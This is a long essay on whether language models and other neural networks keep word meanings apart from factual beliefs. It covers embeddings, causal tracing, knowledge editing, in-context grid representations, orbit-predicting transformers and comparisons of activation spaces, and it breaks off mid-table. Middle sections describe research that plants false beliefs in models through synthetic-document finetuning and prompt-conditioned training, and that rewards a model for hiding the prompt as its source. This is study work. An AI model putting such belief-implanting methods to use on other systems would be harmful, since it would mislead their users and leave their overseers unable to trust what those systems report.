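A dictionary entry for "whale" needs only enough information for a reader to use the word, while an encyclopedia entry also covers migration, songs and the history of whaling. If Quine was right, no principle settles which facts belong in the dictionary. A language model might still store word meanings and facts in different places, and then an auditor could examine its meanings without going through its facts. Researchers can look for these places directly, and they can also change one of a model's beliefs and check whether a concept changes with it.

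### A possible dictionary in the first layer

A token's static embedding is the vector that a language model starts with for that token, before later layers adjust it to the context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether static embeddings work like a dictionary, with an entry that gives each word's meaning. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that people need no such entries, because context can supply all of a word's meaning. If language models worked this way, their static embeddings would be only placeholders, or records of spelling and grammar. This was a real possibility for RoBERTa-base, the model they studied, because it has only 768 numbers for each word but tens of millions of weights in its later layers.

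They sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 embeddings into 200 groups with k-means clustering, which puts each vector in the group whose average is nearest to it, and read through the groups. They set aside 74 that held mostly symbols, word fragments or a handful of tokens. Others grouped words by spelling or grammar, such as words ending in "-ing". They listed 67 groups whose words were related in meaning, including one with "mother", "father" and "dad" and another with "smell", "scent" and "aroma". A second study compared the groups with five psychological measures of words, including how pleasant a word is and how early people learn it, and the results again suggested that the embeddings store meanings.

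So the embeddings are more than placeholders, but they contain more than a dictionary would. One group includes "Trump", "Obama", "Putin", "Tillerson" and "Clinton". These people are all politicians, but that is a fact about the world, and philosophers who think a name means only its bearer would deny that it is part of what the names mean. Grindrod and Grindrod accept that the line between meaning and worldly information is "somewhat blurred" in such models. Rex Tillerson, for example, ran the oil company ExxonMobil before he became US secretary of state in 2017, so a model trained on text from ten years earlier would presumably have placed his name among business executives. The name would have referred to the same man in both models, and its position would have differed only because his career had changed.

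Another way to look for a dictionary in a language model is to test whether it can find a word from its description. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of things and had it supply the words. It produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% with 24. They also measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of concepts. These similarities correlated at 0.97 between a prompt with 24 examples and one with 120, so the concepts kept much the same relations to one another under both prompts.

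That is some evidence for stable concepts, but the task doesn't separate meanings from facts. Two of the paper's descriptions of the moon are "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite". People talked about the moon for thousands of years before anyone knew it was Earth's satellite, so a model that gets from the second description to "moon" may be using its knowledge of astronomy.

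Xu and colleagues also found that the activations had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements of similarity, compared with 0.46 for standard word vectors. The word vectors came from a different system, so the comparison doesn't show how much meaning Llama's own embeddings contain. It does suggest that later layers, which also retrieve facts, contribute substantially to representing what a word means.

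### Tracing a fact through the layers

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find which activations a model needs in order to recall a fact. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Record all the activations and the probability of "Paris".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The model has now lost track of what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Paris" drops.
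3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token put back the activations from the first run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Do this for every layer and token, and calculate each time

effect = P(Paris with noise and one restored state) − P(Paris with noise)

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one state raises it to 0.55, that state has an effect of 0.50.

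Meng and colleagues found large effects in two places. One was the late layers at the last token of the sentence, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". They concluded that the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues added that these layers retrieve many facts about the subject at once, and later layers select the one that completes the sentence. The model has to work this way to some extent because it processes text from left to right, so the later words "is in the city of" can't affect what it retrieves at "Tower".

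Both the embeddings and the middle layers carry word meanings as well as facts. The position of "Tillerson" shows that embeddings already reflect facts. "Eiffel Tower" consists of several tokens and has no embedding of its own, so the network has to build a representation of the tower in the same layers that add facts about it. Causal tracing can't separate these two jobs. A researcher could trace "A man who has never married is a" just as easily, and nothing in the resulting map would show that it concerned the meaning of "bachelor" rather than a fact about the world.

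### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues also used their results to edit models, changing weights in the middle layers so that a model would complete the sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". Such an edit tests separability more directly than searching for storage locations does. If a concept can stay the same when a belief changes, the edit should change some of the model's other answers and leave the rest as they were.

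If the model simply comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should place the tower near the Tiber instead of the Seine and send visitors to Italy. It should still describe the tower as iron and about 330 metres tall, and recognise it from the usual descriptions. The Louvre should stay in Paris. Visitors should still pay in euros, because Italy uses them too. A few consequences are unclear, such as whether Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome or somebody moved it there.

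The edit might instead turn "Eiffel Tower" into the model's name for a different tower, or it might only make the model write "Rome" after certain words.

| Question | The model believes the tower is in Rome | "Eiffel Tower" names a different tower | Only the output has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Which river is nearest? | The Tiber | The Tiber | The Seine |
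| What material is it? | Iron | Whatever the other tower is | Iron |
| Which famous iron tower is in Paris? | None | The same one as before, under another name or none | The Eiffel Tower |

"Rome" may even have become a name for Paris, in which case the model would also put the Louvre in Rome. Like Davidson's interpreter, a researcher can never rule out every such reading, but a few well-chosen questions eliminate most of them. A strict holist would say that the first column also describes a changed concept, but would still need some way to tell the patterns of answers apart.

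Early editing studies often found the pattern in the last column. Meng and colleagues noted that their edits worked in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may still name the Eiffel Tower when a sentence begins with Paris. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for "ripple effects" and found that edited models often kept answers that the edit should have changed. The same year, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit, so it is doubtful that tracing finds where a fact is stored.

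More recent editing methods have not removed the problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used one of them, AlphaEdit, to try to give the language model Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They wrote a long description of a world where this was true, broke it into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model. The model often picked up one aspect or consequence of the claim without forming a coherent belief. AlphaEdit changes short statements, so a long description may be an unfair test of it. But a belief about cakes has many consequences, and a method that transmits only some of them has not changed the belief in the ordinary sense.

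### Training on documents about a false world

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model turn the description of the false world into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped stop the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. They compared this training with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

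The 24 false claims varied in how much they conflicted with what the model had learned. Some concerned events after its training data ended, and others concerned recent events covered in that data, such as a golfer's decision in 2022. One of the more technical claims was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most implausible claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradicted basic knowledge.

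Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. They had models write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They warned models that their training had included something false, gave them texts to criticise that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
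- The internal measure is whether a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classes the claim as true.

Models trained on the documents applied all but the most implausible claims widely and usually defended them. Prompted models also applied the claims widely but often gave them up in an argument. More reasoning made little difference to the trained models. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B mostly kept its implanted beliefs after up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning about whether they were right.

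Truth probes, the internal measure, tended to classify the claims as true in both prompted and trained models, although the prompted models abandoned the claims much more readily. A truth probe alone therefore can't distinguish a belief from compliance with the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and used a probe to look for any direction in activation space that separated truth from falsehood, testing it each time on a subject it had not been trained on. The probe picked out most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. Even when it succeeded, it may have detected the unusual style of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, rather than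 the model's disbelief.

The results for the claim about cakes seem best explained by a change in belief. The new temperature affected the model's answers about ovens, safety and money in ways that make sense only if "cake" and "oven" kept their usual meanings. An atomist would say that the concept of a cake survived a small change in the theory of baking. A strict holist has to say that the concept changed slightly too, but the results can be explained without that extra change.

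The case of gravity is less clear. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet the model called the law false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. Putnam would expect the concept of gravity to survive the loss of one law, but this case is hard to judge because the model hadn't consistently given up the inverse square law.

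The more a claim contradicted basic knowledge, the harder it was to implant firmly. This fits Quine's view that statements differ in how readily we would revise them, though it doesn't show that this is the only difference between them. All 24 claims were about matters of fact, so a better test would be to train a model on thousands of documents in which bachelors have wives. If the model then wrote fluently about bachelors' weddings and anniversaries, most readers would conclude that it used "bachelor" in a new sense, and Grice and Strawson could say that this is the difference they had in mind.

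### Believing whatever the prompt states

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of false beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to predict documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim. Then they tested it on claims it had not been trained on.

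A response counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and didn't name the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model's responses met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were still weaker under pressure than those from a separate training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for relying on claims without mentioning the prompt, but they note that this may only have taught it not to mention the prompt.

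They therefore examined the network with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When the original model processed text that relied on a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent. In the trained model, these words were no more prominent for a false claim than for a true one. This makes it less likely that the trained model was internally treating the claim as false. It doesn't show that the belief was as firm as an ordinary one, since the trained model gave it up more easily in conversation.

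One of the claims was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To test whether a model really used this claim, Sutradhar and Roger asked how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. A model that answers in the thousands has reasoned correctly from the claim, but it may no longer have the concept of New York. On Kripke's view it still does, because it got the name from people who were talking about New York. Someone who thinks that a few central beliefs fix the concept might disagree, as they might deny that Ruth has the concept of a whale if she said that whales have feathers.

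Training a model on one false claim can also affect unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, were real or fictional, and included made-up names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false claim largely lost the ability to tell real things from invented ones, whereas the model trained on many claims kept most of it. Believing that Hogwarts exists doesn't require a new concept of Hogwarts. So if researchers implant one false belief to test whether concepts change too, a change in an unrelated answer may only reflect damage from the training.

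### When a prompt rearranges familiar words

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, where Chalmers places its standing beliefs, but it can considerably change the activations for a familiar word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid.

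To measure whether the model's activations came to reflect the grid, they used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy fell as the list grew longer, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations in a late layer began to look like the grid. Soon afterwards the model became much better at predicting a permissible next word. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one.

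Park and colleagues connect this with theories on which a concept is its conceptual role, and describe the model as adopting new meanings from the prompt. If that is right, a prompt can change a concept within a few hundred words. But a person who plays a board game in which the apple square is next to the sand square learns something about the board, and doesn't acquire a new concept of an apple. Their experiment with the days of the week also counts against a change of concept. When they rearranged the days in a new ring, the ordinary weekly order still accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and the new order appeared in less prominent directions. The model had evidently kept the old relations and added the new ones.

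The model may not even have learned about the board. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying from earlier in the list is enough to predict a permissible move. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple", and that move is always permissible. Two kinds of attention head, the components that carry information between tokens, can do this together. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. With 32 random heads switched off, accuracy was still about 85%.

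The copying may also explain the grid. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's activations end up mixed with those of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with random vectors by adding to each one the average of its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ∈N(i) eⱼ

where N(i) is the set of word i's neighbours. A single round of mixing was enough to make a grid appear in the plot. In Llama, switching off the induction heads left the grid intact even though accuracy collapsed, which suggests that a good map is not sufficient for good predictions. Arditi acknowledges a gap in the explanation, since previous-token heads work from the start of the list but the grid becomes visible only much later.

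Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think both accounts are partly right. They mixed walks through 16 words arranged in a grid with walks through the same words arranged in a ring, and found both layouts in Llama's activations, in separate directions. They also took the final token's activations from a prompt based on one layout and inserted them into a run based on the other. This raised the probability of moves that fitted the first layout, including moves that never appeared in the second prompt. They take this as evidence that the model infers the layout as well as copying. The evidence would be stronger if those moves had not appeared in the first prompt either, because otherwise the inserted activations could contain a prediction that the model made by copying.

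A task that copying can't solve makes it easier to judge whether the model has learned the layout. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues used one in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They followed the random walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and tested the model on a new word. Four openly available models reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid, although their activations reflected its layout. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the learned layouts largely "inert". Leading reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids.

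Models do sometimes use the layouts, however. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the same kind of problem, each with its own random walk and its own arrangement of words. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. A probe could read the layout about equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not improved the models' representation of it. But erasing the layout from the activations harmed the answers more when the examples were present, which means the models were relying on it more. Matsutani and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the possible answers.

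It is reasonable to say that, with worked examples, a model represents where "apple" lies on the grid and uses this to answer questions. This is a temporary belief about how words are arranged, and it does not change the model's concept of an apple. To show that the concept had changed, a researcher would have to find that after the random walk the model no longer treated apples as fruit, or no longer expected them to grow on trees.

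Prompts can change what a word stands for more directly. Arditi mentions 2025 work by Itay Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning. But such changes can be superficial. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues paired a description with an arbitrary label, such as a capital letter, and then gave the model the same description again. When this was the only example in the prompt, the model repeated the label. As they added correctly labelled examples of other things, it went back to the ordinary word.

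## Can networks trained on the same data use different concepts?

Most of the false beliefs that researchers have implanted in language models concern a single claim, such as the right temperature for baking a cake. A larger difference in theory might change a concept more. Planetary orbits are a good test case because physicists can predict them in two quite different ways, and researchers can check which one a network's internal states resemble. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in this section learned from coordinates or game moves and are not language models.

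### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who knows enough of a planet's past positions can predict its future path by fitting an ellipse to them. This method needs concepts that describe the whole orbit, such as the semi-major axis (half the ellipse's longest diameter), the semi-minor axis (half its shortest) and the direction the ellipse points.

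Isaac Newton later explained orbits by a force. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To predict an orbit this way, we compute the force at the planet's present position, use it to move the planet forward by a short time Δt, and repeat. An approximate rule for one step is

p_next ≈ 2p_now − p_before − (GM/r²)Δt² u

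where each p is a position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and u is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the sun to the planet. The part 2p_now − p_before is where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The rest of the formula pulls it back towards the sun.

Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2 and the planet moves in a circle of radius 1. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). Someone using Kepler's method would recognise the circle from earlier positions and follow it round to (0.9801, 0.1987).

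The two predictions are almost the same, and a smaller time step would bring them closer still. But only the Newtonian calculation uses force, and only the Keplerian one uses an ellipse. Both use the planet's position. In Lewis's terms, "position" is an old word, understood before either theory, while "force" and "semi-major axis" are new words that get their meaning from different theories. Newton's theory also covers much more, since it implies that orbits are ellipses and applies to other kinds of motion.

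### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits well, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights and learned from 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen.

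The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force, this time with thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. Two of them were

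F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first of these doesn't contain the distance. For comparison, a simple algorithm that knew the true masses, positions and velocities made predictions by looking up the most similar examples. From those predictions, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The comparison with the simple algorithm shows that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the network had several laws of its own. All five samples came from the same test set, and a search that must return a short formula will probably return a different one for each sample if the numbers follow no simple rule.

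### The inductive bias probe

Any system that learns from a few examples has to extrapolate to other cases, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a network extrapolates according to the states that a given theory distinguishes. In Newton's mechanics, a state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Despite its name, the method does not read anything from activations, as an ordinary probe does. In its simplest form it works like this:

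1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on about 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Record which labels the copy gives to new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

The results yield two scores:

respecting states = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different states)

One of the paper's test cases is a walker that starts on the first of five squares in a row. The network reads a list of the walker's moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. The table shows how often three imaginary networks would give the same label to two of these lists.

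| What the network goes by | "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" (same square) | "Right, right, left" and "right, right" (different squares) |
|---|---|---|
| The walker's square | Always | Half the time, by chance |
| The number of moves to the right | Half the time, by chance | Always |
| Nothing, since it gives every list the same label | Always | Always |

Only the network that bases its predictions on the walker's square does well on both scores. The network that ignores its input respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them. Even a perfect network gives two different states the same random label half the time, so the scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

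A transformer trained on such walks scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both always predicted a legal next move. The walker can make any move except off the ends of the row, so to predict legal moves, a network only has to track whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between.

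For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with numbers computed from the Newtonian state and compared the network with an algorithm that was given that state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The Othello results suggest that a network may rely on something other than the true state. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares, and the network learns to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them.

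Two different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. The other four kinds of network they tested also scored lower when the next moves were the same. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong, but the legal moves on the board it wrote often matched those on the real one.

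So these networks tend to group boards by what can happen next, which is the distinction their training task requires. Someone who wanted only to predict the next move could do it with the concept of a board that allows certain moves, without the concept of a black tile in a particular corner.

But the grouping is only a tendency. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict whether black or white had more tiles, the transformer trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without earlier training. It must have learned more about the board than which moves were legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found the same thing with ordinary probes. The probes read squares from the activations more accurately when those squares affected the next legal moves, but they also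 did better than chance on the other squares.

Rofin and colleagues traced this to different effects of training. The error in predicting the next move pushes a network to represent only the squares that matter for that move. But a square that is irrelevant now may matter later, and errors in later predictions also change how the network processes earlier moves. The network also uses the same weights throughout the game, so what it learns about a square when that square matters is still available when the square doesn't. Training a network only to predict the next step can therefore produce concepts that the next prediction doesn't require.

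Researchers can also miss a network's concept by looking for a slightly different one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on an Othello network was right about 75% of the time when it classified squares as black, white or empty, but about 99% of the time when it classified them as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, but only the second matches the layout of the network's activations. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on which boards are the same, not on how anyone describes them.

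### Did fine-tuning destroy the concept of force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and objected to the fine-tuning. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the computation needed to estimate force had happened in the network. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, its predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true forces.

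They also found that fine-tuning had made a planet's speed and distance from the sun harder to read from the activations. They blame the data, in which the sun always had the same mass. This seems a fair criticism of the test on our solar system. It applies less clearly to the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they fine-tuned that network on thousands of systems whose stars varied in mass.

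Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and a probe on the unchanged activations estimated energy with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned about energy during the test.

Still, a correlation of 0.91 means that the probe accounts for only about 83% of the variation in force, and its estimates were off by about 25% on average. The network had evidently encoded only something close to force. A linear probe can also show only that force is readable from a network, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on Newtonian states when it learns something new. A network could encode force without relying on it, just as a person may know Newton's law and not think of using it.

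Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later had similar trouble with fine-tuning in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of almost the same size on orbits, then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. They compared the directions of the predicted and true forces using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random directions. The average was only 0.34, even though the force always points at the star and the input included the star's position. It rose to 0.54 when the network used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its activations should change as the planet moved. These figures come from a single training run, and Internò and colleagues' objection to fine-tuning also applies to them.

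### How context length changes the concepts

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Vafa and colleagues' network had not learned Newtonian mechanics, and made three changes to the set-up.

The first concerned the 7,000 bins, each of which starts training with its own random vector. A network therefore has no initial information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and positions on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions so poorly can hardly compute distances, let alone forces, so Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

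This caused small errors to build up as a network predicted one step after another, and the planets in its predictions often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

Finally, they trained networks with different context lengths on the same kind of simulated orbits. The context length is the number of past positions that a network can use. Newton's method needs only the last two positions, as the worked example shows, but fitting an ellipse to noisy positions works better with many. They used linear probes to look for the force and its components, and for the ellipse's axes and direction. The table gives the approximate results from whichever layer worked best.

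| Context length | Force, R² | Force, unexplained variance | Ellipse, R² | Ellipse, unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 10% | 0.998 | 0.2% |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 100 times as much of the variance in force unexplained as an R² of 0.999, so the typical error is about 10 times as large. For the ellipse, the short context leaves about 50 times as much variance unexplained as the long one, so the typical error is about 7 times as large.

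Between these two lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. They also predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. The network with the better theory by a physicist's standards was therefore worse at the task. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines* (Yang, 2026), an informal follow-up, also found that a network with a context of 100 leaned towards Kepler. Adding information about the relation between the sun and the planet to its input more than halved this lean but did not reverse it.

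### Does the concept depend on the method?

Liu and colleagues' networks learned from the same kind of orbits but precisely computed different quantities, in each case the one that the network's likely method of prediction needs. This favours the view that concepts depend on theories. If a network could acquire the concept of force regardless of its method, changing the context length shouldn't have made so much difference.

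However, neither network entirely lacked the other's concepts. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's pull depended only on the planet's position, so any network that represented the position had enough information to calculate the force, and two exact positions a known time apart are enough to calculate the ellipse. The networks therefore differed less in the information they had than in how much of the calculation they had already done. A linear probe can add up activations but can't divide by the square of a distance, so it gives an accurate force only if the network has already done that step or something equivalent.

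The less accurate readings are harder to interpret. An R² of 0.9 could come from a rough concept of force, or from other quantities that usually vary with force, such as the planet's position. In the second case, the network might have no concept of force.

The experiment also can't show that the method caused the concept. The researchers chose the context length, and a network given only two positions cannot fit a curve to a hundred. The short context may have determined both the method and which quantities were useful to compute. A better test would hold the context length fixed, remove the force from the activations and see whether the predictions got worse.

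Christou and colleagues trained a network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit, as well as its next position. In three training runs, this cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, even though the network didn't use the extra output when forecasting. Teaching a network a physical concept may improve its predictions, but this training also supplied information about masses and velocities. When they gave that information to both versions of the network, the one trained on angular momentum made more accurate forecasts in only three of five runs.

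The probes also don't show whether the networks use force or the ellipse at all. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that probes for the state of a board game and the part of the network that predicts the next move relied on almost independent directions in the activations. So that network may have predicted moves largely without the information the probes found.

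Liu and colleagues' networks also had only one task, predicting planetary motion. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's essay about the orbit study, points out that several theories may do equally well at this task. People can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, for instance. Liu suggests training networks on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting a simple curve fails but Newton's laws still hold. If such a network developed a precise concept of force even with a long context, the concept would depend less on context length than these experiments suggest, and more on the range of things the network has to predict.

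An atomist can accept all of this. Both of Liu and colleagues' networks represent the planet's position, so there may be enough common ground to translate between them. The evidence that concepts depend on theories concerns quantities like force, which physicists introduced as part of a theory. It doesn't show that a concept like "planet" would change in the same way.

### The test on language models

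Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put examples in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the size of the force at ten of them. It called these numbers "outcomes" without saying they were forces. The models had to fill in the missing outcomes.

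The problem is easy for anyone who guesses that the outcomes are forces. The masses in a solar system don't change, so the force is k/r² for some constant k, and one example gives k. In the prompt that the paper prints, the outcome is about 0.0000291 at a position where r² is about 728, so k is about 0.0212. At the last position listed, r² is about 657, so the outcome is about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formulas that symbolic regression found for them were wrong, though simpler than those for the orbit network. But these models had been trained on a great deal of physics, and all three could state Newton's law when asked, so their failure doesn't show that they had no concept of force. They may not have identified what the unlabelled numbers were, or they may have identified them correctly and made mistakes in calculating hundreds of values. Telling the models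 that the outcomes were forces would help to distinguish these explanations.

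## When can systems with different theories share a concept?

Fodor and Lepore objected that if holism is true, people with different beliefs cannot share a concept. Some philosophers replied that people only need similar concepts, and neural networks gave them a way to measure similarity. More recently, researchers have looked for mathematical conditions under which two systems that make the same predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into one another, however different their theories are.

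### Concepts as positions in a space

Starting in the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of activations. A network layer with 50 units has a 50-dimensional space, one dimension per unit, and each input produces one point in it. Training moves these points until inputs the network has to treat alike lie close together. A network that recognises faces, for instance, ends up with a region for each person, and the typical point in a region is a prototype.

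Churchland thought that such a space was also a theory. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of his view of theories, describes his example of someone who sees a piece of string coming out of a bush and realises that it is a mouse's tail. On his account, the person realises this because the sight activates their "mouse" prototype, and all explanatory understanding consists in activating prototypes. One person's space of heavenly bodies could be organised around the earth and another's around the sun. A concept is then a place within a theory and moves when the theory changes, so Churchland's concepts are not separable in identity from theories.

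Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody could compare two such spaces. If Ruth's network has 50 units and Omar's has 80, no point in one space is also a point in the other. Even if both have 50, the seventh unit might respond to size in Ruth's network and to colour in Omar's. To match the dimensions, Churchland would have to say when two of them have the same content, but his theory was supposed to explain sameness of content.

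### Comparing distances instead of positions

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell suggested comparing the distances between points instead of the points themselves, which avoids having to match the dimensions. They proposed this in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, a conference paper that they expanded in 2000. The table shows three imaginary networks that have each processed pictures of a trout, a whale and a cow.

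| Network | Trout | Whale | Cow | Trout to whale | Whale to cow | Trout to cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 9) | (1, 7, 9) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

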